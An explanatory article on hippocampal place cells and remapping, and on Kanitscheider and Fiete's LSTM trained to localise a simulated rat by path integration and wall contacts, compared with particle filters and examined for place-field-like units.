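# Place-Cell-Like Units in Recurrent Networks Trained to Navigate and Map

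## Place cells, self-localisation and recurrent networks

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the mammalian brain that serves memory and navigation. Each one fires mainly when the animal is in a particular part of its environment, called the cell's place field. Artificial neural networks can develop units with a similar property. In *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses about how the brain solves hard navigation problems*, Kanitscheider and Fiete (2016) trained a network to estimate the position of a simulated rat, even in rooms not used in training. They found stable place fields among the network's internal units, although nothing in the training procedure specified them.

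A place-like unit is an artificial unit that is active in only one or a few places. The term describes only where the unit is active, not what it does for the network.

### Place cells and the cognitive map

The first evidence for place cells came from a short paper, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky's *The hippocampus as a spatial map* (1971), which described recordings from 76 units, most of them presumably single neurons, in 23 freely moving rats. Eight of the 76 responded only, or most strongly, when the rat was in one part of a small platform and facing in one direction. Four of the eight also needed a particular sensory stimulus. The clearest example fired only while an experimenter held the rat still in certain positions, and it stopped firing when the lights went out. The eight differed from ordinary sensory cells because the cue behind their responses was hard to find. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky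 rotated the platform, shut off noisy equipment and blocked parts of the view, mostly without effect. They suspected, but had not proved, that each cell depended on several interchangeable cues, and they proposed that the hippocampus supplies the rest of the brain with a "spatial reference map".

Eight cells were weak evidence for that proposal, but later recordings confirmed the basic observation. A place cell typically has one or two fields, which can be anywhere in an environment and usually stay in the same place while the environment is unchanged. Researchers have since found such cells in bats and humans too (Barry and Burgess, 2014, *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Location*).

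The psychologist Edward Tolman had already argued in 1948 that a rat learning a maze builds something like a map of it, rather than just a chain of responses to stimuli. In one experiment, rats learned a roundabout route to food. The experimenters then blocked the route and offered a fan of new paths, and the rats most often chose one that ended almost exactly where the food had been. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, disputes later readers' view that Tolman's paper broke with behaviourism, and places it within an argument among behaviourists. This is a reason not to read today's notion of an internal representation back into the paper.

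O'Keefe and Nadel (1979), summarising their book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*, made the hypothesis much more definite. Their map is a set of place representations, connected by rules that stand for the distances and directions between places. They contrasted it with route strategies, such as approaching a light or turning right at a corner. An animal with a map can locate itself, locate food or danger that it cannot currently perceive, and travel between two places by any open path, whereas an animal that has only routes is stuck when a route fails. On this account a place cell is one element of a map, and a collection of place cells forms a map only if the distances and directions between places are also represented.

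Other cells in and around the hippocampus respond to different aspects of space:

- Grid cells fire at many points, which together form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. Hafting and colleagues (2005) described them in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex*, the entorhinal cortex being a main source of input to the hippocampus.
- Border cells fire along the edges of an environment, for example next to a wall.
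- Head-direction cells fire when the animal's head points in a particular compass direction, wherever the animal is.

### Remapping

A place field belongs to one environment. Remapping is a change in which place cells are active, or in where or how strongly they fire, when the environment changes. Latuske, Kornienko and colleagues (2018) review its forms in *Hippocampal Remapping and Its Entorhinal Origin*. In global remapping, a cell's firing pattern in one environment does not predict its pattern in the other, where the cell may fall silent or fire in an unrelated spot. In rate remapping, the fields stay in place and only the firing rates inside them change. In partial remapping, an intermediate form, some cells keep their fields and others do not.

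Leutgeb and colleagues (2005), in *Independent Codes for Spatial and Episodic Memory in Hippocampal Neuronal Ensembles*, showed how different the two main forms of remapping are. In one condition they left the recording box in the same place and changed its colour or shape. In the other they used identical boxes in two different rooms. Changing the box from black to white produced rate remapping in CA3, a subfield of the hippocampus. The typical cell's firing rate changed about fourfold, but the median correlation between a cell's two firing maps was still 0.82. Changing the room produced global remapping, with a median correlation of −0.10.

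In global remapping, the group of cells active at a given spot is unique to one environment, so the activity identifies the environment as well as the spot. However, *Hippocampal remapping as hidden state inference* (2020) points out that the categories of remapping are not strictly exclusive, and cites evidence that some reports of global remapping may come from misaligned maps. If an animal's whole map rotates by 90 degrees relative to the box, a point-by-point comparison will show almost no similarity, even though the fields have kept their positions relative to one another. The same error can occur with artificial units, especially when the rooms being compared have different shapes.

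### Path integration and the circular problem of SLAM

An animal or a robot has two sources of information about its position: its own movements, and the things it senses around it. Path integration uses only the movements. McNaughton, Battaglia and colleagues (2006), in *Path integration and the neural basis of the 'cognitive map'*, describe it as the integration of linear and angular self-motion without reference to external cues. If the agent moves with speed $s_t$ in direction $\theta_t$ during a step of length $\Delta t$, it updates its estimated position like this:

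$$\hat{x}_t = \hat{x}_{t-1} + s_t\,\Delta t\,(\cos\theta_t,\ \sin\theta_t)$$

Animals can keep track of their position in the dark. Barry and Burgess describe gerbils that search for a missing pup and then return with it directly to the nest. If an experimenter first rotates the gerbil slowly enough that its sense of balance does not detect the turn, the gerbil's heading is off by the angle of the rotation.

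Each step adds an error, and nothing in the equation removes it. If the errors are independent and average zero, their typical total grows with the square root of the number of steps, so an error of 1 cm per step becomes about 10 cm after 100 steps and about a metre after 10,000. Heading errors are worse because they send all later steps in the wrong direction. Hamsters in the dark can no longer go straight to the nest after roughly three circuits of an arena. For rats, Kanitscheider and Fiete cite an estimate that path integration deteriorates within a few minutes, whereas the spatial tuning of the animals' neurons remains stable for tens of minutes, so something must be correcting the drift.

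Landmarks can correct drift in an agent's estimate of its own position if the agent knows where the landmarks are. In an unfamiliar place, it has to work out a landmark's position from its drifting estimate, then use the landmark to correct that same estimate. Kanitscheider and Fiete call this a "chicken-or-egg" problem. In robotics, estimating one's position and the layout of an unknown environment together is called simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM.

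An agent can map its surroundings and locate itself on the map at the same time, even though each task depends on the other. Suppose that an agent starts from a known point and soon meets a pillar, when its position estimate is off by 5 cm. It records the pillar 5 cm from its true location. Ten minutes later, when the estimate is off by a metre, the agent meets the pillar again and uses the recorded location to bring its error back down to about 5 cm. The correction cannot reduce the error below its level at the first encounter, but it stops the error from growing. Standard SLAM algorithms generalise this by keeping a joint probability distribution over the positions of the agent and all landmarks, and updating it with each movement and observation.

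Real landmarks are seldom as informative as the pillar. A wall looks or feels the same along its length, so detecting it only narrows down the agent's position, and two corners may be indistinguishable. The agent then needs memory to combine several ambiguous encounters with the movements between them.

### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

A feedforward network computes its output from the current input alone. A recurrent network also feeds its own previous activity back in. In the simplest version,

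$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

where $x_t$ is the input at time $t$, and $h_t$ is the hidden state, a list of numbers giving the activity of the network's internal units at that moment. Training sets the weights $W$ and $U$ and the offsets $b$. The hidden state is the network's only record of the past: whatever an earlier wall contact contributes to the present position estimate, it must contribute through $h_{t-1}$.

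Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on tasks with long delays, because the effect of an early input tends to fade or blow up as it passes through the same weights again and again. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to deal with this. Each LSTM unit has a separate memory cell $c_t$ and a set of gates, which take values between 0 and 1. Kanitscheider and Fiete used a common later variant with a forget gate and with "peepholes", connections that let the gates depend on the memory cell directly. Its equations are:

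$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + v_f \odot c_{t-1} + b_f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + v_i \odot c_{t-1} + b_i)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + v_o \odot c_t + b_o)\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range 0 to 1, $\odot$ means multiplication unit by unit, and the $v$ terms are the peepholes. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory is kept from the previous step. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate value $g_t$ enters the memory. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory passes into the unit's activity $h_t$, which the other units and the output layer receive.

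The fourth equation is the important one for navigation. When $f_t$ and $i_t$ are both close to 1, the memory cell adds each new value to a running total. If the new value is proportional to the rat's eastward velocity, the total is proportional to its eastward displacement, and the unit is performing path integration. If a wall contact then drives $f_t$ towards 0, the old total disappears and a corrected one can replace it. A trained network need not work like this, and with hundreds of interacting units it may do something much harder to describe, but the example shows that these equations allow both path integration and correction. Once training is over, the weights no longer change, so anything the network learns about a new room has to be stored in $h_t$ and $c_t$.

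### Rate maps and spatial information

To find out whether a unit responds to place, researchers make a rate map. They divide the floor into small bins, let the animal or simulated agent wander until it has covered most of them, and compute the unit's average activity in each bin. For a neuron, this is the number of spikes (brief electrical pulses) divided by the time spent in the bin, and for an artificial unit, it is the mean activity over all visits to the bin. A place cell's map shows high activity in one or two patches and little elsewhere.

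A score makes it possible to compare thousands of maps without looking at each one. The usual choice comes from Skaggs, McNaughton and colleagues, in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Deciphering the Hippocampal Code*. In its per-spike form the spatial information of a cell is

$$I = \sum_i p_i\,\frac{r_i}{r}\,\log_2\frac{r_i}{r}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of time that the animal spends in bin $i$, $r_i$ is the cell's mean rate there, and $r = \sum_i p_i r_i$ is its overall mean rate. Bins with a rate of zero contribute nothing. The result, in bits, measures how much a single spike narrows down the animal's location.

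Take four bins that the animal visits equally often, and a cell with rates of 8, 0, 0 and 0 spikes per second. The mean rate is 2, so the ratio in the active bin is 4, and $I = \tfrac14 \times 4 \times \log_2 4 = 2$ bits. That is as it should be: a spike picks out one bin in four, which takes two yes-or-no questions. A cell with rates of 3, 2, 2 and 1 has the same mean, but its ratios are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, and

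$$I = \tfrac14\,(1.5 \times 0.585 + 0 + 0 - 0.5 \times 1) \approx 0.09 \text{ bits.}$$

A real cell that Skaggs and colleagues chose as an especially good example carried 1.82 bits of information per spike about location, compared with 0.37 about head direction and 0.02 about running speed.

The score ignores how the bins are arranged. On a floor of 16 bins, a cell that fires equally in four adjacent bins scores 2 bits, and so does one that fires equally in four scattered bins, so a high score does not establish that a unit has a single compact field. Chance also raises the score, because an untuned cell's firing always looks slightly uneven in a short recording. To control for this, Skaggs and colleagues shifted each spike train in time relative to the rat's path, repeated this 100 times, and counted a cell as spatial only if its real score was well above the shifted scores.

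The formula is also harder to apply to artificial units, because its derivation assumes that a cell either spikes or does not in each brief instant. An LSTM unit has graded activity that can be negative, and the logarithm of a negative ratio is undefined, so the activity must first be shifted or clipped. This choice affects the score. For example, adding a constant to a unit's activity lowers $I$, even though it does not change the information available to other units.

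### Tuning, decodability and use

Saying that a trained network "has place cells" can mean that single units are tuned to place, that position can be decoded from the network's activity as a whole, or that the network uses a world model. A world model is an internal representation of the environment's state or structure that is used for prediction or action. The three claims need different evidence, and none automatically follows from another.

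Rate maps are enough to show the tuning of a single unit, but decodability is a property of the whole population. To test it, researchers train a decoder, a separate and often linear model, to compute position from the hidden state on some trajectories, then check its accuracy on others. Latuske and colleagues report that recordings from groups of hippocampal cells accurately predict an animal's location.

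Position can be decoded from units that have no place fields. Suppose one unit's activity rises steadily from the west wall to the east wall, and another's rises from south to north. If the activity starts from zero at the wall, each unit scores only about 0.28 bits, yet without noise the two together would give the position exactly. With noise, position can still be decoded by combining many weak signals. Skaggs and colleagues estimated that an average CA3 cell conveys only about 0.1 bits per second about a rat's position, and that a cell receiving input from 10,000 of them could still form a moderately precise estimate within 5 to 10 milliseconds.

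If a network is trained to report its position, that position can almost certainly be decoded from its hidden units. The output layer of Kanitscheider and Fiete's network is a linear decoder of the hidden units, so if the reported position is accurate, position is linearly decodable. Being able to decode position is more surprising when the network was trained to do something else.

To say that a network uses its place-cell-like units is to make a causal claim. A unit could have a perfect place field but only zero-weight outgoing connections, so that removing it would change nothing. A decoder can also pick up information that the network never uses. The evidence from animals is suggestive. When experimenters move cues so that a rat's place fields rotate, the rat searches in correspondingly rotated places. Barry and Burgess add that behaviour generally matches the place fields even on trials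 when the fields fail to follow the cues. But a shared cause, such as the animal's sense of direction, could shift both the fields and the behaviour. Intervening on the cells themselves would provide stronger evidence. Such interventions are easy in an artificial network, where a researcher can delete any unit or overwrite any part of the hidden state and observe the effect on the output.

Showing that the output depends on an internal position estimate would not settle whether the network has a map. Kanitscheider and Fiete argue that it must have one, at least in unfamiliar rooms, because an agent with noisy senses cannot stay localised there unless it builds a map as it goes. Path integration alone would drift, which supports their argument, but it is less clear how much of a map the agent needs. To correct its position, it needs some record of the walls it has touched, and that record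 could contain much less than the distances, directions and alternative routes that O'Keefe and Nadel had in mind.

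## The localisation tasks and how well the LSTM solves them

Many models of place cells and grid cells are networks that researchers wired by hand to reproduce a known firing pattern. In *Making our way through the world*, Kanitscheider and Fiete (2017) argue that such a model can show how a circuit might work but seldom why the brain has that pattern. They proposed training a network on a hard navigation problem first and then comparing its units with neurons. The comparison means little unless the problem is hard and the network solves it well.

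### Rooms and senses

The network's inputs come from a simulated rat that wanders at random through a room with ten straight walls. Kanitscheider and Fiete made each room by placing ten corners around a central point and drawing each corner's distance from the centre at random. The mean distance was 1 m in the task with a single room and 33 cm in the other tasks.

The rat cannot see, hear or smell its surroundings. At every step the network receives noisy measurements of the rat's speed and heading. On the occasions when the rat touches a wall, the network also receives noisy measurements of the distance to the wall and the angle between the wall and the rat. All walls feel the same.

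The size of the noise follows *Maintaining a Cognitive Map in Darkness* (2012), in which Cheung, Ball and colleagues estimated from recordings how fast a rat's sense of direction drifts without vision. They then simulated rats with that drift in a circular arena 76 cm across. After about three minutes, path integration was on average no better than a random guess.

Featureless walls alone do not help a rat locate itself either. If a rat at the edge of a circular arena of radius $R$ ignores the wall and treats every point on the floor as equally likely, the mean squared distance between its true position and these candidate points is $1.5R^2$. If it uses the contact and considers only points along the wall, this distance rises by 33% to $2R^2$. Averaging the candidates does not help, because the average is the centre of the arena in both cases. But when Cheung and colleagues combined path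 integration with wall contacts and a memory of the arena's shape, the position estimate stayed better than chance for the full 48 minutes of the simulation.

A numerical example shows why the combination works and why it is difficult. If each step adds an independent error of 5 cm, the typical error after 100 steps is $5 \times \sqrt{100} = 50$ cm, which is more than the average distance from centre to corner in the smaller rooms. Suppose the rat then touches an east–west wall whose location it knows, and can feel its distance from the wall to within 2 cm. Its north–south error falls to about 2 cm, but its east–west error stays at 50 cm, because the contact would have felt the same anywhere along the wall. To correct its east–west position, the rat has to reach a wall that runs in a different direction before new step errors make its north–south position inaccurate again.

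It also has to work out which wall it has touched. The angle helps because a rat that knows its own heading can infer which way the wall runs, and few walls in an irregular room run the same way. However, the heading is noisy too, so walls with similar orientations are easy to confuse.

### Three tasks

Kanitscheider and Fiete trained separate networks on three tasks. In all of them, the test trials use paths that did not occur in training.

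- In the localisation-only task, every trial takes place in the same room, but the rat starts from a random point. The network has to report the rat's position relative to a fixed point in the room, which it can find only from wall contacts and what it has learned about the room's shape.
- In the specialised task, each trial takes place in one of 100 rooms that also served for training, and the network receives no label for the room. The rat always starts from the same point inside it. The network has to report the position and identify the room.
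- In the generalised task, every trial takes place in a new random room. The network has to report the position relative to the starting point, without ever having received any information about this particular room.

Only the generalised task is full SLAM, because in the other two the layout of every room is available during training. The specialised task is an intermediate case: the 100 room shapes are known, but the network must still identify which room it is in.

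The network does not choose where the rat goes in any of the tasks. A reviewer for NIPS (2017), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, pointed out that a real rat may care about where it has to go rather than its absolute position.

### The network and its training

The recurrent layer has 256 LSTM units with forget gates and peepholes. Two output units give the rat's estimated coordinates, each as a weighted sum of the LSTM units' activities. The specialised task adds 100 outputs, one for each room. A softmax function turns their activations into positive numbers that add up to 1, which can serve as probabilities.

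Training makes the following cost as small as possible:

$$L_t = \lVert \hat{x}_t - x_t \rVert^2 - \lambda \log p_t(r)$$

The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the estimated position $\hat{x}_t$ and the true position $x_t$. The second is the cross-entropy, which is large when the network assigns a low probability $p_t(r)$ to the correct room $r$. It applies only when the network has to identify the room. Kanitscheider and Fiete tuned the weight $\lambda$ so that the room term was half the position term.

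Squared error is lowest when the network reports the average of all possible positions, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the wall contacts so far fit two places 60 cm apart equally well. If the network reports one of them, it is exactly right half the time and 60 cm off the other half, an average squared error of 1,800 cm². If it reports the midpoint, it is always 30 cm off, and the squared error is only 900 cm². Training therefore favours the midpoint, even though the rat is not there. To compute the average correctly, the network needs information about the alternatives as well as the most likely position.

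The localisation-only network trained on 5,000 trials, each a separate random walk. The specialised network trained on 250,000, about 2,500 per room, and the generalised network on 300,000. Kanitscheider and Fiete used Adam, a common form of gradient descent, and limited the size of the gradients to keep training stable. They chose the weights that did best on 1,000 validation trials and measured performance on another 1,000 test trials.

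The training is supervised. It compares every estimate with the true coordinates, which no outside source gives to an animal. Kanitscheider and Fiete acknowledge that such training is slow and does not resemble known forms of synaptic learning. They suggest that it might correspond to evolution, and the quick localisation within a trial to what an animal does in a new place during its life.

### The particle filter

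To judge the network's accuracy, Kanitscheider and Fiete needed to know the best accuracy possible with the same noisy data. In principle, they could calculate this by exactly updating the joint probability distribution used in SLAM, but the number of states grows too quickly with the number of landmarks for this to be practical. In their 2017 review, they count three variables for the animal's position and orientation and one for each of $K$ landmarks. If each variable can take $M$ values, there are $M^{3+K}$ combinations, so ten landmarks and ten values per variable give $10^{13}$.

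A particle filter approximates this calculation with a limited number of guesses, called particles. Each particle is one complete hypothesis about where the rat is and which way it is facing, and places with many particles are places where the rat probably is. The filter repeats a cycle of three steps:

1. Move. The filter shifts every particle by the measured movement plus a random error of the expected size. Since each particle gets a different error, the cloud of particles spreads out, which reflects the growing uncertainty of path integration.
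2. Weight. The filter gives each particle $k$ a weight proportional to $p(z_t \mid x_t^{(k)})$, the probability of the current measurement $z_t$ if the rat really were at that particle's position $x_t^{(k)}$. If the rat feels a wall 3 cm away, a particle about 3 cm from a wall gets a high weight and a particle in the middle of the room gets almost none.
3. Resample. The filter draws a new set of particles from the old set, choosing each with a probability proportional to its weight. Likely particles are copied several times and unlikely ones disappear.

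For example, a particle filter might start with 1,000 particles spread evenly over the floor of a square room with sides of 1 m. The rat touches a wall and, for simplicity, knows its heading accurately enough to tell that it is the north wall. If only particles within 5 cm of that wall fit the contact, about 50 survive, and resampling turns them into 1,000 particles in a strip along the wall. The rat then walks away diagonally until it touches the east wall, 60 cm further east. The filter discards particles that started in the eastern 60 cm of the strip, because they have passed through the wall, and most of the others, because they are still too far west. The remaining 50 or so are within 5 cm of the east wall and locate the rat to within about 5 cm in both directions, which neither contact could have done alone.

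The cloud of particles can take any shape. In the simulations by Cheung and colleagues, it often formed a crescent along the wall of a circular arena, so the average of the particles lay in the hollow of the crescent, away from most of them. In the ten-sided room, the filter also often produced long arcs or several separate clusters. A method that stores only a best estimate and a margin of error would represent such shapes badly.

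For the localisation-only task, Kanitscheider and Fiete gave a 1,000-particle filter the exact coordinates of the walls and the same noisy measurements that the network received. They call this filter the optimal Bayesian estimator, but a particle filter approaches the optimum only as the number of particles grows and if its assumptions about the noise are correct. In one room with a known shape, 1,000 particles should come fairly close.

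### Results in one familiar room

At the start of a trial, the localisation-only network has no information about the rat's position in the room, and its average error is large. The error falls sharply within about five wall contacts and stays bounded for the rest of the trial. Both the speed of this fall and the final error match the particle filter's. The network had to learn the shape of the room from 5,000 training walks, whereas the filter was given the wall coordinates.

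Kanitscheider and Fiete added two simpler methods as controls. Pure path integration does badly because it cannot find an unknown starting point and its errors accumulate.

The second control, a single-hypothesis filter, is more informative. Like the particle filter, it uses movements, wall contacts and the shape of the room, but it keeps only one position estimate, which it moves with the rat and corrects at each contact. Kanitscheider and Fiete regard it as a simplified version of attractor models of the brain, in which a single bump of neural activity represents the animal's current position, follows its movements and jumps to a corrected position when the animal meets a landmark.

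This method partly recovers from the unknown start, but its error then rises steadily and ends far higher than that of the network or the particle filter. This is probably because a featureless wall often leaves several possible locations. A method that tracks only one hypothesis has to pick one immediately, and if it picks the wrong stretch of wall, it has discarded the information it needs to recover.

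The comparison shows that the LSTM does more than add up velocity in its memory cells and reset the total at each wall contact, which is the simplest account of how it might navigate. A network that did only that would presumably have errors like those of the single-hypothesis filter. The trained network must therefore retain more from past contacts than one corrected position. The comparison does not show what form this extra information takes, or whether it amounts to a probability distribution. Answering those questions requires examining the network's hidden state.

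### Results in a hundred familiar rooms

In the specialised task, the rat starts from a known point, so the position error is small at first. The error then grows because the network relies almost entirely on path integration until the rat has touched some walls. After a few contacts, the network identifies the room and can use the contacts to correct its position estimate, so the error falls. From then on, the network is as accurate as a particle filter given the correct room from the start.

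Within 200 seconds of exploration, the network identifies the right room in nearly 100% of trials, compared with 1% by guessing. This is quick for a rat that can only feel the walls, since path integration remained useful for only about three minutes in the circular arena of Cheung and colleagues.

A filter that is given the correct room sets a demanding standard for estimating position, but it can't be used to judge how well the network identifies the room. Kanitscheider and Fiete therefore also ran particle filters that were given all 100 room shapes and had to infer which one was correct. Each particle then includes a guess about the room, which makes the filter fragile. If 10,000 particles are divided evenly at the start, each room gets only 100. A few unlucky measurements can eliminate every particle for the correct room, and because resampling only copies existing particles, the filter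 can't consider that room again. Roboticists call this particle depletion. Even with 10,000 particles, the filter sometimes settled on the wrong room too early. The network took longer to settle on a room but was right more often.

Depletion is a weakness of the plain particle filter. One remedy is to add some random particles at every step, and another is to make the filter itself trainable. *Particle Filter Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) describes an LSTM with 30 particles, each with its own learned memory. In one example from a symmetrical environment, the particles first converged on a wrong and distant position, then spread out again and converged on the right one. They could recover because their movements were learned and did not have to follow the robot's physical motion.

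### How many particles is the network worth?

Kanitscheider and Fiete concluded from these comparisons that their 256 units perform about as well as a filter with 10,000 particles, and they call the network extremely efficient. The second NIPS reviewer thought the plotted results put the network level with about 4,000 particles. The reviewer also asked whether the filter was under the same pressure as the network to identify the room correctly. If some of the 100 rooms are alike, a filter could choose the wrong one and still estimate the position well, so the equivalent number of particles could differ between identifying the room and estimating the position.

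Units and particles are not directly comparable, but we can count the numbers each method carries from one step to the next. The network carries 512, an activity and a memory value for each LSTM unit. Ten thousand particles require 40,000, because each has two coordinates, a heading and a room. By this measure the network is much more compact than the particle filter, whether the filter uses 4,000 or 10,000 particles.

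The advantage disappears when the weights are included. The recurrent connections of 256 LSTM units require $4 \times 256^2 = 262{,}144$ weights, and the network uses all of them at every step. Checking 10,000 particles against ten walls takes 100,000 comparisons, each with a few operations, so the two methods do roughly similar amounts of arithmetic. The filter also stores the rooms compactly, as 100 lists of ten corners, or 2,000 coordinates in all. The network does efficiently compress the changing part of the problem, the information about this trial's position and room, into a small state.

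Kanitscheider and Fiete make a similar comparison with a model of the hippocampus that Samsonovich and McNaughton designed by hand in 1997. That network stores many maps in one set of connections, at 0.004 maps per neuron. A hundred rooms would take 25,000 neurons, and path integration needs a second layer six times as large, for a total of 175,000. The third NIPS reviewer doubted that the comparison was fair, since an LSTM unit, with its gates and separate memory, can compute more than a neuron in the older model can. Accuracy is a better argument for the LSTM, because the older model corrects its position estimate by resetting it, as the single-hypothesis filter does, and that method performed far worse in the familiar room.

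### Missing baselines and earlier networks

The third reviewer, who admitted to not knowing the SLAM literature well, complained mainly that the network's performance was hard to judge without a comparison to a state-of-the-art SLAM system. This comparison matters less for the familiar rooms, because no system can do much better than a good Bayesian estimator that has the exact shape of the room. The network matched such an estimator in the single-room task, and also in the hundred-room task once it had identified the room. An off-the-shelf system might not run on this task, because robots usually use lasers to measure the distance to many surfaces at once, while the simulated rat feels one wall at a time.

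The objection is stronger for identifying the room, where the network was compared only with a plain particle filter, which has a known tendency to collapse. A better filter might have matched the network with far fewer particles. The generalised task raises a further difficulty because Kanitscheider and Fiete gave their reference filter the room's shape, so it did not need to do any mapping.

The first reviewer was unimpressed for another reason, arguing that an LSTM is a powerful general-purpose learner and had presumably seen enough paths over so many training trials to do well on most new ones. This fairly describes the results in the familiar rooms, where the test walks were new but the rooms and the noise were the same as in training. The good performance is therefore less surprising, but the network still solves the task well enough that its units are worth examining.

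The same reviewer objected to the claim that this was "the first neural solution to the SLAM problem", citing models from 1996, 2000 and 2007, but Kanitscheider and Fiete kept the phrase in the abstract of the conference version. The 2007 model, described in *RNN-based Learning of Compact Maps for Efficient Robot Localization* by Förster, Graves and Schmidhuber, is the closest in method. It was an LSTM trained to report which room of a simulated house a robot was in. The house measured 10.5 by 18.9 m and had 15 rooms or room-like areas. The network received only laser distances in 36 directions, with no information about the robot's movements. It named the correct area about 80 to 83% of the time on test runs without obstacles, and 55% of the time with 20 slowly moving obstacles.

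That network solved a different problem. It output the name of an area, not coordinates, and Förster and colleagues trained and tested it in a single house. It was also bidirectional, processing each recording both forwards and backwards, so its answer for a given moment could depend on later measurements. Kanitscheider and Fiete's network has to estimate position from past inputs alone. In their discussion, they make the narrower claim that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first fully neural solution to match SLAM methods based on particle filters. The 2007 network does not contradict this claim.

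## Place fields and remapping in the LSTM's units

Kanitscheider and Fiete kept the weights of their trained networks fixed and sent the simulated rat on new random walks. They mapped where in the room each hidden unit was active, much as a physiologist does for neurons in a real rat.

Typical units of the specialised network have much the same activity map on two different walks through the same room. The two walks reach any given spot at different times, by different routes and with different accumulated errors, so a unit whose activity depended on the time since the start, or on the latest turn, would have a different map on each walk.

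In another room, some of these units become inactive and others become active in an unrelated place. Units that were active together in the first room no longer are. Kanitscheider and Fiete identify this as global remapping. The generalised network also remaps, even between two rooms it was not trained in. The localisation-only network has stable fields in its one familiar room, but elsewhere it has neither stable fields nor consistent remapping. All three networks have the same kind of LSTM layer, so the architecture alone does not produce a separate map for each room. The separate maps most likely result from training in many rooms.

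The output layer limits how complete the remapping can be, because its weights are the same in every room. Two spots with the same coordinates in different rooms must therefore give the same two weighted sums, however much the individual units change. Suppose the eastward output is the sum of two units' activities. In room A, the first unit's activity equals the eastward coordinate and the second unit is silent, and in room B the reverse is true. Each unit seems to remap completely, yet the sum is correct in both rooms. With 256 units, the activities can change in many ways without changing the position output.

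In a sample of 20 units, activity depended weakly or not at all on the rat's heading, although every hidden unit receives heading information. Rodent place cells in open arenas also respond little to heading. But place cells in bats can be tuned to heading, as Kanitscheider and Fiete note, and the eight units O'Keefe and Dostrovsky first described in rats also depended on the direction the animal faced.

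### Measuring similarity within and between rooms

A few example maps could be lucky choices. Kanitscheider and Fiete therefore computed how similar the hidden units' activity was in pairs of trials. They plotted the distribution of these scores for pairs from the same room, for pairs from different rooms, and for a control in which they randomised the rooms. Their main text does not define the score, but the usual choice for such comparisons is the Pearson correlation. For two rate maps $a$ and $b$ with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, it is

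$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

Take a floor with four bins and a unit with the map (4, 0, 0, 0). Its mean is 1, so its deviations from the mean are (3, −1, −1, −1). If a second walk gives the same map, both the numerator and the denominator are 12, and $r = 1$. If the field is in the third bin in another room, the map there is (0, 0, 4, 0), with deviations (−1, −1, 3, −1), and

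$$r = \frac{-3+1-3+1}{12} = -\frac{4}{12} \approx -0.33.$$

The value is negative because the field leaves one bin and fills another, which has a large effect when there are only four bins. It does not mean that the second map is the opposite of the first. If the field lands in a random bin, $r$ is 1 a quarter of the time and −0.33 the rest of the time, so its average is zero. A single unit can keep its field by chance, so researchers compare whole distributions with a shuffled control.

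In both the specialised and the generalised network, activity is similar between trials in the same room and about as dissimilar between rooms as in the randomised control. The rat hippocampus behaves similarly. In *Place cells in the hippocampus*, Alme, Miao and colleagues recorded from the subfield CA3 in eleven rooms and found uncorrelated firing patterns in all 55 pairs of rooms, with little overlap between the groups of active cells. However, their rooms had nearly identical geometry, so the rats must have used other cues to tell them apart. The LSTM's simulated rat can feel only geometry, so it could not distinguish eleven rooms of the same shape.

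Correlation cannot detect pure rate remapping. For example, the maps (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0) have a correlation of 1, although activity has fallen by three quarters. The correlation $r$ is also undefined for a unit that is silent throughout one room, because its deviations from the mean there are all zero. Leaving such units out of the analysis discards one of the main signs of global remapping.

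### A few selective units and many unselective ones

In any one room, a few of the LSTM's units are highly selective for place and many are barely selective, so the distribution of selectivity has a long tail. The same units tend to be unselective in every room. Kanitscheider and Fiete compare this unevenness with evidence that a small share of hippocampal neurons carries much of the spatial information. They find it notable because their network performs very well, although one theory of efficient coding predicts that information is spread evenly.

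The first NIPS reviewer asked how selectivity was measured. The choice of measure affects the exact shape of the selectivity distribution, since LSTM activity can be negative and the usual spatial information score requires positive rates. It affects the tendency of the same units to be unselective across rooms less.

Some of the unselective units appear to help identify the room. In the specialised network, units with stronger connections to the 100 room outputs tend to be less selective for place. Kanitscheider and Fiete liken some of the unselective units to context cells, hippocampal neurons whose firing depends more on the situation than on the exact location. They leave open what the others do.

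The link between low selectivity and room identification makes sense because the correct answer is the same everywhere in a room. A unit that is active throughout room A and silent in room B carries no information about position within either room, but it separates the two rooms perfectly. A unit with a field in one corner of room A can help only while the rat is in that corner. The reviewer argued that the finding is unsurprising because any model that solves the task has to represent information that does not depend on position. That is true of the network as a whole, but the individual units could still depend on position. For example, twenty units whose fields together cover room A could also identify it if the output layer added up their activity. The negative correlation suggests that the LSTM relied only partly on such groups.

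Connection strength is still indirect evidence. A unit with strong connections may hardly vary in activity, or other units may cancel its effect. A better test would be to delete the unselective units and measure how much worse the network becomes at identifying rooms.

### How closely the units resemble place cells

The third NIPS reviewer mainly complained that the published fields do not look like those of rodents, which are typically compact and roughly round. The reviewer asked to see the maps of all the units. Kanitscheider and Fiete's figure shows only four maps, described as typical, from each of two networks.

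The LSTM's units resemble place cells mainly in their stability and remapping, and much less in the shape of their fields. Selectivity has a long tail across the 256 units, so only a minority can have sharply localised activity. The task does not require compact fields, because the position output can combine any activity patterns, positive or negative, and training did not penalise units for being active everywhere. Learning to navigate does not by itself make LSTM units localised either. In *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025), the hidden units of an LSTM agent that learned to navigate to rewards had spread-out tuning, unlike typical place cells. Kanitscheider and Fiete suggest that biological constraints such as non-negative activity might produce sparser responses.

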